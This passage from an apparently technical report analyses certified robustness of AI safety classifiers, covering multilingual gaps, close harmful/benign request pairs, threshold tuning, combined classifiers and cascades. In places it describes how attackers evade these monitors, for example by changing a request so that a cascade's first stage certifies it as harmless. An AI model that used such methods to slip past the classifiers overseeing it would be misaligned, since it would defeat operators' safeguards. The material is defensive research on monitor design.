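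Erase-and-check's guarantee against nonsense strings is the same in any language, because those strings use up the token budget at the same rate. But longer requests need more checks, which are likely to raise more false alarms. To cover a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt, erase-and-check needs 431 checks for the 11-token request and 1,211 for the 50-token one.

A low token count can also be a bad sign. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer uses less than half as many tokens for Shan as for English. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that tokenizers may replace long stretches of text in a script they do not cover with a single "unknown" token, which may explain the low count for Shan. Harmful and benign requests could then look identical to the classifier. A certificate would hold for any change within such a stretch, but only because the classifier's input would stay the same.

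Better tokenizers would reduce the problem but not remove it. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers for 97 languages. Ratios still varied widely with equal amounts of data and equal vocabulary sizes, but choosing a vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences. A multilingual classifier usually has one shared vocabulary, so a simpler solution is to count edits in characters, as LipsLev does, or in whole words.

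Buyers can measure the ratios even when a vendor keeps its tokenizer private. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) reports ratios for recent Claude models, measured with 7,991 requests to Anthropic's free token-counting service.

### Smaller margins

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by the classifier's Lipschitz constant L, which is the same for every language, so a smaller margin always means a smaller certified radius. Suppose L = 2, and a harmful request has a margin of 3 in English and 0.6 in Tamil. The classifier flags both versions, but their radii are 1.5 and 0.3. At a required radius of 0.5, only the English version counts towards certified recall.

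The Tamil experiment offers indirect evidence that margins shrink. The share of posts scoring between the two thresholds rose from 13.8% in English to 63.7% in Tamil. This is only a rough indication because the range also includes posts far from 0.5, such as one that scores 0.05. In the chat-model study, Zhang and colleagues repeated each prompt ten times and found that answers varied more between safe and unsafe in low-resource languages, which also suggests smaller margins.

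But a classifier can be inaccurate and still have large margins. Tasawong and colleagues expected middling scores for prompts that human annotators found neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, but the three models they examined often gave extreme scores. If a classifier is equally overconfident in a language it handles badly, it could miss harmful requests by a large margin. Certified recall would still be low, but the cause would be missed requests rather than short certified radii.

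### Languages with variable spelling

Certified training could also narrow the gap. Speakers of many languages spell the same word in several ways, especially when they write in the Latin alphabet. The Hindi word for "life" can appear as "zindagi" or "jindagi", which differ by one letter. A classifier that has learned to ignore such differences needs fewer examples of each spelling.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) trained English text classifiers to give the same prediction when up to a set number of characters, such as three, are replaced. The same training might help with variable spelling, but the certificate would also have to cover insertions to handle pairs like "nahi" and "nahin", two spellings of the Hindi word for "not".

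The benefit would be smaller in a language where changing one letter often produces a different common word, because the classifier would have to ignore distinctions that matter. Switching scripts would also exceed any realistic edit budget because it replaces every character. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) contains hate-speech tests in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, in Latin letters and in mixtures of the two, so it could be used to show which of these forms benefit.

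Ordinary training on spelling variants might bring the same gain without a certificate. Jia and colleagues got much of the robustness that way on one English task, so a fair test needs to include a classifier trained this way for comparison.

### Translating into English first

An operator could translate every request into English and classify the translation. The synonym lists, tokenizer and training data would then suit the language being classified. But the certificate would cover changes to the English translation, not the changes an attacker makes to the original request.

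Suppose a classifier reads T(x), the translation of a text x, and has a certificate that covers every text within distance r of T(x). If an attacker sends x′ instead of x, the certificate applies only if T(x′) is within r of T(x), and changing one letter in the original could alter a whole clause in the translation. A proof that the translation changes by at most K times as much as the original would give a certified radius of at least r/K around x. With r = 2 edits and K = 5, that guaranteed radius is less than one edit, so it covers no changes to the original. Translators are usually transformers, for which useful bounds of this kind are hard to obtain.

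Translation also introduces errors when there is no attack. *SEA-Guard* (2026) warns that machine translation performs poorly for many Southeast Asian languages and often leaves out culturally sensitive topics, so harmful content could be lost too. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes translations that add toxic words missing from the original, which could cause false alarms. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* links this added toxicity to translations that depend little on the source text and change easily.

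Higher English scores in multilingual benchmarks do not show that translating text into English before classifying it would work. Azime and colleagues generated their prompts in English and then translated them into the African languages. A real service would have to translate its users' own writing into English.

Two methods can certify the original text if they treat the translator and classifier as a single system. Randomized smoothing would add noise to the original, translate every noisy copy and take a vote, which would require thousands of translations per request. Erase-and-check would translate the original and each shortened version of it, so covering a 20-token suffix would require 21 translations. Erase-and-check's usual guarantee holds if the translator always gives the same output for the same input. Neither method would recover harmful requests that the translator garbles.

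### An experiment to settle the question

The experiment would apply the audit procedure described earlier to each language. The ordinary and certified classifiers would share one multilingual base model, and a third classifier would train on altered texts but have no certificates. The main result would be the extra loss, which is the fall in clean recall in a given language minus the fall in English.

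Changing one part of the design at a time would separate the possible causes:

| Change | Expected result if that cause matters |
|---|---|
| Replace automatic synonym lists with lists that native speakers have checked | Clean recall rises where lists were wrong; certified recall falls where they were empty |
| Count edits in words instead of tokens | Differences in certified recall between languages shrink |
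| Group requests by the ordinary classifier's margin | Languages lose similar amounts of certified recall at equal margins |
| Add languages with variable spelling | The certified classifier loses less there, or gains |

If the two classifiers disagree on 7% of harmful texts in each language, detecting an extra loss of five points takes about

7.84 · (0.07 + 0.07) / 0.05² ≈ 440

harmful texts per language. The test set by Azime and colleagues has about 500, but each scenario supplies two of them, so they carry less information than 500 independent requests. Its 500 or so safe prompts per language are too few to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the experiment would also need many thousands of benign requests that speakers of each language wrote themselves.

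## Subtle requests and small changes of wording

Some harmful requests differ from benign ones by only a word or two. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tests vision-language models on questions such as "Can I cut this with the guard on?", which becomes unsafe when "off" replaces "on". A safety classifier should give the two versions different verdicts. But a certificate requires the same verdict across the whole perturbation set, so if the set around one question contains the other, a certified classifier must get one of them wrong.

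### How far apart opposite requests must be

Let h be a harmful request, b a benign one, and D the distance between them. Suppose a classifier labels both correctly and has a certificate of radius ε for each. Every input within ε of h must then get the verdict "harmful", and every input within ε of b the verdict "benign". The point halfway between them is D/2 from each. If D/2 were no more than ε, that point would need both verdicts. Hence

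D > 2ε.

With a one-sided certificate, only h has a protected region, which can extend almost to b, so the condition is only

D > ε.

A certificate for embedding shifts covers the halfway point even if no sentence corresponds to it. The same limits apply to edits. Turning "on" into "off" takes two character edits, with "of" in between, so D is 2. A certificate for one edit can be one-sided but not two-sided, because "of" is one edit from both words. If each edit can replace a whole word with any other, D is 1 and even a one-sided certificate for one edit is impossible.

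For a score F with Lipschitz constant L, the scores of h and b can differ by at most L · D. If both verdicts are correct, that difference is the sum of the two margins, so

margin of h + margin of b ≤ L · D.

Dividing by L shows that the two certified radii add up to at most D. If the two questions about the guard are 0.3 apart and L = 2, their scores can differ by at most 0.6.

| Score, guard off | Score, guard on | Radius, guard off | Radius, guard on |
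|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 (false alarm) | 0.35 | none |

In the last row, the unsafe question's radius exceeds 0.3, which is possible only because the classifier also flags the safe question. Every benign request within ε of a certified harmful request becomes a false alarm, so a one-sided certificate shifts the loss to people whose legitimate questions resemble harmful ones.

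*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that if two training examples of different classes are very close, any classifier that fits both must have a large Lipschitz constant L near them. An ordinary network can fit both, but a larger L does not increase the certified radii, because each radius is a margin divided by L. Better proof methods would not help either, because the decision boundary has to pass between the two examples.

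### Classifiers that ignore changes in meaning

A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when a small change to the input alters the correct label. The best evidence that robust training causes this comes from images of handwritten digits.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, first showed that ordinary testing can miss the problem. Their artificial task was to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A classifier that ignored ten of the dimensions was almost always right on test data. But an attacker could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored dimensions, and the classifier would still classify it as inner.

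Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a digit classifier with certificates in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each test image, they found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then altered the test image, within a fixed limit, to look more like it. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded for 37% of images and manual editing for 88%.

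The certificates guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of that size. On the 100 automatically altered images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the label would stay the same, even where people thought it should change.

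Ordinary networks also make this mistake, though less often. An undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the images that people read as a new digit after pixel changes of up to 0.3. A network trained to resist attacks of that size gave the new label for none of them.

Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 per pixel were more vulnerable than the undefended one, so the problem is not limited to radii as large as 0.4. It is also hard to tell from a dataset which radius is too large. Yang and colleagues measured a gap of at least 0.812 between test digits and training digits of other classes. By the rule D > 2ε, a radius of 0.4 would just be acceptable, yet people could draw a different digit within that radius of most images. The rule missed those drawings because the dataset did not contain them. A developer who measures the gap between harmful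 and benign training prompts could make the same mistake, because users can write requests that fall in between.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off in text. They trained language models with SAFER, the smoothing method described earlier, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack succeeds if the model wrongly changes its answer. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model wrongly keeps its answer.

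| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful but antonym attacks somewhat more successful. BERT's clean accuracy hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not notice either effect. The balanced method also trains on antonyms, pushing their representations away from that of the original sentence. It made antonym attacks much less successful but lost more than half of SAFER's improvement against synonym attacks.

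These figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct answer. When the researchers added or removed a negation instead, they found no significant trade-off on this task, but they did find one on the task of spotting duplicate questions. On a toxicity dataset, the available models already misclassified almost every text with added toxic words, so the researchers could not measure a trade-off. Whether certified training makes safety classifiers excessively invariant is therefore still untested.

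### Measured distances between texts

A useful radius would cover harmless rewordings but exclude changes that reverse the meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured both for short software and clinical instructions. The study audited a program that compares the embeddings of an instruction and its rewritten version to check that the meaning is the same. It reports cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. For embeddings of length 1, the Euclidean distance is

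√(2 · (1 − cosine similarity)).

The sentence "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same sentence beginning with "Administer" had a similarity of 0.9608, which is a distance of 0.28. The table converts the full ranges of similarity to distance.

| Type of rewrite | Number | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the meaning | 56 | 0.832 to 0.9997 | 0.02 to 0.58 |
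| Keeps the meaning | 15 | 0.869 to 0.993 | 0.12 to 0.51 |

Even a one-sided certificate would need a radius of about 0.02 or less to exclude every change in meaning, which is too small to reach the nearest faithful rewrite, 0.12 away. With this embedding model, no radius covers the faithful rewrites without also covering reversals.

Choosing a separate radius for each text would not solve the problem. In another experiment, Frias tested 20 sentences in nine embedding setups, comparing a version that reversed the sentence's meaning by changing few words with a faithful restatement in new words. The reversal was closer to the original in all 180 cases, so any radius that covered the restatement would have covered the reversal too.

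Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding setups placed a paraphrase closer than a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons. However, wording affects distance more than meaning does, and people can reverse an instruction with one word but often use many new words to restate it.

Single words show the same overlap. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, found that synonym and antonym pairs had much the same distribution of similarities in several embedding models, from the older word2vec to recent ones from OpenAI. In the tests of *Sentence Smith* (2025), antonyms accounted for 31% of the errors that embedding models made on altered sentences, negation for 29%, and replacing a word with a broader term for only 9%. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*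 (2026) reports that some models could not tell a negated sentence from a harmlessly altered one, while others could. The choice of embedding model therefore matters, and a buyer can test models before any certified training.

None of these studies tested harmful requests. A safety classifier's own embeddings might separate opposites better, since it is trained to classify them differently. In the only related measurement, Thapliyal's, a certified radius of 0.001 covered just the closest synonyms.

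### How ordinary classifiers handle close pairs

A contrast test pairs harmful texts with benign ones on the same topic, often with similar wording. It exposes classifiers that react to dangerous-sounding words. *Poly-Guard* includes such a test for 19 safety classifiers. Language models wrote requests that break a specific safety rule, then wrote counterparts on the same topic that comply with it. The table gives recall for four of the classifiers.

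| Classifier | Social-media messages | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 36.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% |

In code generation, the best of the 19 classifiers caught only 56.1% of the harmful items. High recall can also be misleading. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the harmful legal items, but its F1 score was 62.2 out of 100. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, flagging everything would give an F1 score of 66.7. Llama Guard 2 apparently detected legal topics but didn't distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

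These weaknesses leave little margin to certify. Benign prompts near the boundary also make detection harder for methods that use a model's internal signals. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that harmful and safe prompts were harder to tell apart when the safe set contained prompts on sensitive topics instead of routine requests.

Training on closely matched pairs of prompts may help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open safety classifier, pairs every harmful subcategory in its training data with a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent. The smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of benign ones, averaged over seven public benchmarks. Not all of those benchmarks are contrast tests, so the averages do not isolate the effect of the pairs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though for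 chat models rather than separate classifiers. Its pairs kept the same event or institution but changed a request to explain into a request to advocate, and training on them sharply reduced wrongful refusals.

Training on close pairs of harmful and benign requests teaches a classifier to change its verdict after a small edit, whereas certified training teaches it to keep the verdict. A developer can combine them only if the perturbation set excludes the edits that separate the pairs. To check the result, an auditor can count the pairs in which both verdicts are correct and the pairs in which both texts get the same verdict. If certification increases the number of same-verdict pairs, the classifier has become less sensitive to the difference between harmful and benign requests.

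Indirectly worded harmful text may contain no hostile words at all. *HatePrototypes* (2025) tested safety classifiers on one such kind of text, implicit hate, which expresses hostility without open insults or slurs. One classifier, BLOOMz-Guard, scored 49.5 out of 100 on a collection of these texts. Its score rose to 60.9 when the researchers classified each text by comparing the model's internal representation of it with prototypes of hateful and non-hateful texts. BLOOMz-Guard's categories include insults, threats and attacks on identity, so hate is within its intended scope.

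### Harm that depends on context

Some requests are subtle because the information that makes them harmful is outside the request. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent cases. A reader can judge shallow cases from the surface meaning. Targeted cases require working out who the target is, and context-dependent cases require background that the text doesn't give. Only the shallow cases fit the usual idea of a small change in wording.

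*SameFact* (2026) isolates the role of context with 300 pairs of tasks for AI agents. The tasks in each pair have the same instructions and proposed action but differ in one fact, which determines whether the action is safe. For example, deleting a folder might be safe if a backup exists and harmful if it does not. A classifier that reads only the instructions cannot distinguish the two cases, with or without a certificate. If it also reads the fact, the two inputs are long and differ in one small detail, so the distance limits apply again.

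Harm can also build up over several messages. Someone might ask which gym a neighbour uses, then when the neighbour usually leaves, then which streets on the way home have no lighting. A classifier that reads each message separately may correctly pass all three, and the certificate for each message covers only alterations of that message. If the classifier reads the whole conversation, the certificate covers small alterations of it, but asking the same questions in another order or splitting them differently would usually exceed an edit budget.

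Reading more context can still improve detection. *Poly-Guard* found classifiers more reliable on conversations, in which the user's intent emerges gradually, than on single requests. That gain comes from giving the classifier more information, which a larger certified radius would not provide.

### Looking for a distance that follows meaning

The conflict between certificates and close pairs depends on how one measures distance. If one counted replacing "on" with "off" as a large change and a rewording that keeps the meaning as a small one, a certificate could cover the rewording without covering the replacement.

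Synonym lists already do this in a limited way. The perturbation set contains only the swaps on the list, so "on" and "off" conflict only if the list links them. But developers often build these lists from embeddings. Chen and colleagues used nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and Luisto's results suggest that such neighbours can include antonyms. This may explain some of the increase in successful antonym attacks after SAFER training, although the researchers did not test it.

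A general solution is much harder. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with the correct labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because a program with that distance and one labelled example of each class could classify any new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

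A certificate requires only that every harmful request be more than 2ε from every benign one. Harmful requests may be far from each other. The proof therefore does not rule out a distance that works for a limited set of edits.

Researchers have made some progress towards one. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reweights existing embeddings so that negation has a larger effect, though this lowers their correlation with human similarity ratings by about 1%. For single words, Luisto lists trained classifiers that tell synonyms from antonyms with F1 scores of up to 0.94, or 0.89 when no test word appeared in training. These classifiers still make errors that an attacker could search for.

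A learned distance, like translation into English, needs its own guarantee. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) shows that a certificate of radius ε in the embedding space gives a radius of only ε/K around the original input, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the embedding network.

The original limit therefore still applies. If two opposite requests are D apart in the original space, the network can move them at most K · D apart. Two-sided certificates of radius ε in the new space require K · D > 2ε, so the corresponding radius in the original space, ε/K, is less than D/2. With D = 0.3 and K = 10, the questions about the guard could be 3 apart in the new space, which allows a radius of almost 1.5 there but less than 0.15 in the original space.

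A better distance therefore makes the certificate useful only if the developer can prove that the rewordings an attacker might use stay within ε in the new space. A program can check every swap that a synonym list permits, but nobody can list every paraphrase of a request.

Attempts to make similarity checks follow meaning have also failed on new texts. Frias tried to correct the drift check by accounting for word overlap. The corrected check's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 75.0% on one set of test texts but 53.3% on a set from a separate writing session. Guessing would give 50%. A vendor who offers a certificate based on meaning should therefore show how it performs on close pairs that someone else wrote.

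## Reducing the loss or moving it to someone else

When an audit shows that certification has lowered recall for some kinds of harm, the operator can try several remedies. Some make the classifier better at separating harmful requests from benign ones, and others only change who bears the loss. Adjusting thresholds is the easiest first step because it needs no retraining.

### Thresholds and weights by category

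Suppose a classifier computes a separate score for each category of harm, and the service blocks a request if any score exceeds its category's threshold. Lowering one threshold raises recall and enlarges the certified radii for that category, but it also blocks more users whose benign questions resemble it. If each of 20 scores wrongly flags 0.05% of benign requests, the service can wrongly block up to 1% of them.

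The service should compare every score with its threshold. If it first guesses the category and applies only that category's threshold, an attacker could alter the request until the guess changes to a category with a higher threshold. A certificate for the score would not rule this out.

Developers can also reweight the training data, counting each error on a rare class more heavily. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, analysed this for a linear classifier and two bell-shaped classes, and found that the weight changes only the threshold. In one dimension, let harmful inputs average η and benign ones −η, with a spread of 1. If benign inputs are K times as common and each missed harmful input counts ρ times, the best threshold is

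ln(K/ρ) / (2η).

The table shows the effect for K = 99.

| η | Weight ρ | Threshold | Clean recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 98% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

The closer together the classes are, the more the same correction harms benign users. Robust training tends to bring classes closer together inside the network, and Wang and colleagues saw the effect in an image experiment with 5,000 examples of one class and 50 of another. When they trained on attacked images, increasing the rare class's weight from 1 to 150 raised its clean accuracy from 0% to about 60% but lowered the common class's from 100% to 60%. With ordinary training, large weights hardly hurt the common class.

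Reweighting has also had mixed results in certified training. Xin and colleagues added weights to the plain noise training used for smoothing. For one hard image class, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 22.3% to 50.6%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Weighting several classes together gave a gain of 5.5 points. On skin cancer images, recall rose from 15% to 20%, but the reported precision implies that the false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 7%. Comparing the old and new classifiers at equal false-alarm rates, as in the audit, would show whether the weights did more than move the threshold.

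Each category's threshold also needs checking after every model update. Shire and Kim count a threshold as damaged if the false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. A drop is easy to overlook because users do not complain about it, but it can mean the classifier is missing more harm.

### Blocking when either classifier flags

An operator can run the certified classifier alongside the ordinary one and block a request if either flags it. The combination catches every harmful request that at least one of them catches, so its recall is at least as high as that of the better classifier.

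The combination also keeps one-sided certificates. If the certified classifier provably flags every permitted alteration of a request, the combination blocks them all, whatever the ordinary classifier does. Requests that only the ordinary classifier flags still have no certificate.

However, the two classifiers' false alarms can add up. Suppose each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the ordinary classifier has 90% clean recall, the certified one has 80% clean recall and 50% certified recall, and 6% of harmful requests get past both. The operator can keep the total false-alarm rate no higher than 0.5%, regardless of how the false alarms overlap, by allowing each classifier 0.25%. The last row of the table assumes that scores follow bell curves and that the correlation between the two classifiers' scores stays the same.

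| Set-up | Clean recall | Certified recall | Benign requests blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alone, 0.5% | 90% | 0% | 5,000 |
| Certified alone, 0.5% | 80% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Either flags, 0.5% each | 94% | 50% | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Either flags, 0.25% each | about 90% | 41% | 2,500 to 5,000 |

If each classifier is allowed to block 0.5% of benign requests, the combination catches 40 more of every 1,000 harmful requests than the ordinary classifier alone, and blocks up to 5,000 more benign requests per million. This moves the loss from the people whom missed requests would harm to benign users. If the two classifiers together are allowed to block only 0.5%, clean recall is about the same as for the ordinary classifier alone, and 41% of harmful requests receive a certificate. Most of the burden then falls on the operator, who needs more computation to run a second classifier.

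In that last case, recall can still fall despite the proof, which compares the classifiers only at the thresholds in use. At 0.25%, the ordinary classifier's recall is 85%. If the certified classifier catches nothing extra, the combination's recall is also 85%, five points below the ordinary classifier's at its old threshold.

Blocking every request that either the certified or the ordinary classifier flags does not preserve a two-sided certificate, which covers both "harmful" and "benign" verdicts. Suppose both classifiers pass a benign request. The certified classifier is guaranteed to pass it after any single word swap, but the ordinary one would flag it after a particular swap. The combination then passes the original and blocks the altered version. A "benign" verdict keeps its certificate only if both classifiers have one, so anyone who can plant text in the input can still cause false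 alarms.

Evidence for the rule comes from monitors without certificates. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained safety classifiers on a restricted dataset and tested them on kinds of misbehaviour absent from it. Combining a classifier with detectors of unfamiliar text raised average recall from 39% to 45%. Such detectors can mistake unusual text for harmful text, so the benchmark includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Speakers of languages rare in the training data could bear many of the extra false alarms.

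*ReAP* (2026) combines two failure monitors for robots and shows how much the increase in false alarms depends on the overlap between monitors. In 150 runs of one robot-control model, the better monitor caught 58 of 75 failures with 13 false alarms. Flagging a run when either monitor flagged it caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, which is two more false alarms for each extra failure caught. With another model, the same rule caught 51 of 60 failures instead of 47, with only one more false alarm.

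The two classifiers should therefore make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's later system, reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. The combination is failing if the certified classifier catches almost no harmful requests that the ordinary one misses, and most of its false alarms are on requests that the ordinary one allows.

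### Mixing the two scores

An operator who needs certificates for both verdicts can average the classifiers' probabilities instead. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, use

(1 − α) · g + α · h,

where g is the ordinary classifier's probability for a label, h is the robust classifier's, and α is the robust classifier's share of the weight. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who controls g completely can shift the gap between two labels by at most 1 − α in the wrong direction. The robust classifier contributes α times its own gap. The verdict therefore holds if α is at least one half and the robust classifier's gap stays at or above

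(1 − α)/α

for every permitted alteration. At α = 0.8 the required gap is 0.25, and at α = 0.6 it is 0.67. If a request has a gap of 0.9, and that gap can shrink by 2 per unit of change in the input, the certified radius is 0.45 for the robust classifier alone, 0.33 at α = 0.8 and 0.12 at α = 0.6.

Mixing recovers only the harmful requests that the robust classifier is unsure about. Suppose α is 0.6 and the ordinary classifier gives a harmful request a probability of 0.99. If the robust classifier gives it 0.3, the mixture is 0.58 and the service blocks it. If the robust classifier gives it 0.1, the mixture is 0.46 and the request gets through, although the either-flags rule would have stopped it.

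Bai and colleagues tested the method on images. On unaltered images, the robust network's average gap was 0.85 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so the ordinary network, which was more confident, could often correct the robust network's mistakes. The method worked less well with smoothed classifiers, since a smoothed classifier with less noise certified more images than the mixture did at equal clean accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) reports that tuning α and the noise level together extends the certified radii without lowering clean accuracy. If a safety classifier had small gaps on harmful requests, mixing would remove most of those requests' certificates.

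### Sending doubtful cases to another model or a person

A cascade passes some requests to a second stage. In Anthropic's later system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the safeguards used roughly an eighth as much computation as an earlier two-stage version. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability.

In such a cascade, the second stage can block a request only if the first stage flags it. A certificate for the second stage alone is of little use, because an attacker can evade the first-stage probe. A certificate for the first stage alone guarantees only that the request reaches the second. A certified block needs certificates from both stages, and its radius is the smaller of their two radii. Anthropic's system also takes a weighted average of the two stages' raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's. Raw scores have no upper or lower limit,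 so an attacker who drove the probe's score down far enough could make any certificate for the second stage useless.

Another design runs several certified classifiers in turn and accepts the first verdict that has a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the resulting certificates can be false even when each classifier's own certificates are valid. Suppose the first classifier cannot certify its verdict on a harmful request, but the second certifies the request as harmful. The cascade then reports a certified "harmful". The attacker makes a small change that leads the first classifier to certify the request as harmless, and the cascade lets it through.

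Attacks based on this flaw succeeded on up to 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% but classified only 11% of images correctly under attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitoring Google's AI models, cites this warning when it describes how cascades save computation. Mangal and colleagues offer a weighted vote whose certificates are valid. A safety cascade can also avoid the flaw by stopping early only on "harmful" verdicts, which gives the same results as the either-flags rule while saving some computation.

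A third design chooses between a certified and an ordinary model for each input. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) send an image to the smoothed model if that model is confident, and otherwise to a more accurate ordinary model. The choice needs its own certificate because an attacker could otherwise change which model receives the input. The final certified radius is the smaller of the selector's and the smoothed model's, and images sent to the ordinary model get no certified radius. The table gives results on ImageNet, where a higher setting sends more images to the smoothed model.

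| Selection setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model only) | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1 (smoothed model only) | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Moving from the last row to the second recovers 23 points of clean accuracy and loses 14 points of certified accuracy, which is a good trade overall. But the inputs that lose their certificates are the ones the smoothed model classifies with low confidence. In a safety classifier, these might include many rare or subtle harms. Measuring certified recall for those categories would show whether they do.

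Sending doubtful requests to human reviewers changes what a certificate can guarantee. Suppose L = 2, the service blocks requests that score above 0, and reviewers see those between −1 and 0. A harmful request that scores 0.6 stays blocked under any alteration smaller than 0.3, and is either blocked or reviewed under any alteration smaller than 0.8. The 0.8 radius holds for the whole service only if the reviewers also recognise the altered request as harmful.

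The width of the review zone determines the review workload. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a cascade whose thresholds differ by type of harm. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates requests scoring from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30. If most benign requests score close to zero, the wider margin would escalate much of the traffic.

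Review also shifts the burden between groups of users. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), predictive uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so their requests would wait for a reviewer more often. The Tamil posts described earlier are an extreme case. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier abstain usually raises average accuracy on the decisions it still makes, but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Abstention works better when the classifier starts out equally accurate for all groups. An operator should therefore track the share of requests sent to review, and the errors among the rest, for each language and category.

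### Training for the worst class

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to retrain a smoothed classifier to improve its weakest class. The method uses a confusion matrix, a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of class-j examples that the classifier labels i. Entries for correct labels are set to zero, so each column adds up to one class's error rate. The matrix's largest eigenvalue summarises the errors in one number. The worst class's error on the same data is at most that number times a constant, which was close to 1 in simulations with random matrices.

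Training then repeats these steps:

1. It classifies noisy copies of the training examples and fills in the matrix.
2. It calculates how much each entry contributes to the largest eigenvalue.
3. It adds an extra loss to each example, weighted by the contribution of that type of error.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after ten passes of this training, starting from networks trained with noise.

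| Noise level σ | ℓ2 radius | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst class, before | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 71.4% | 71.8% | 38% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 32% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4% | 41.2% | 14% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 2% | 4% |

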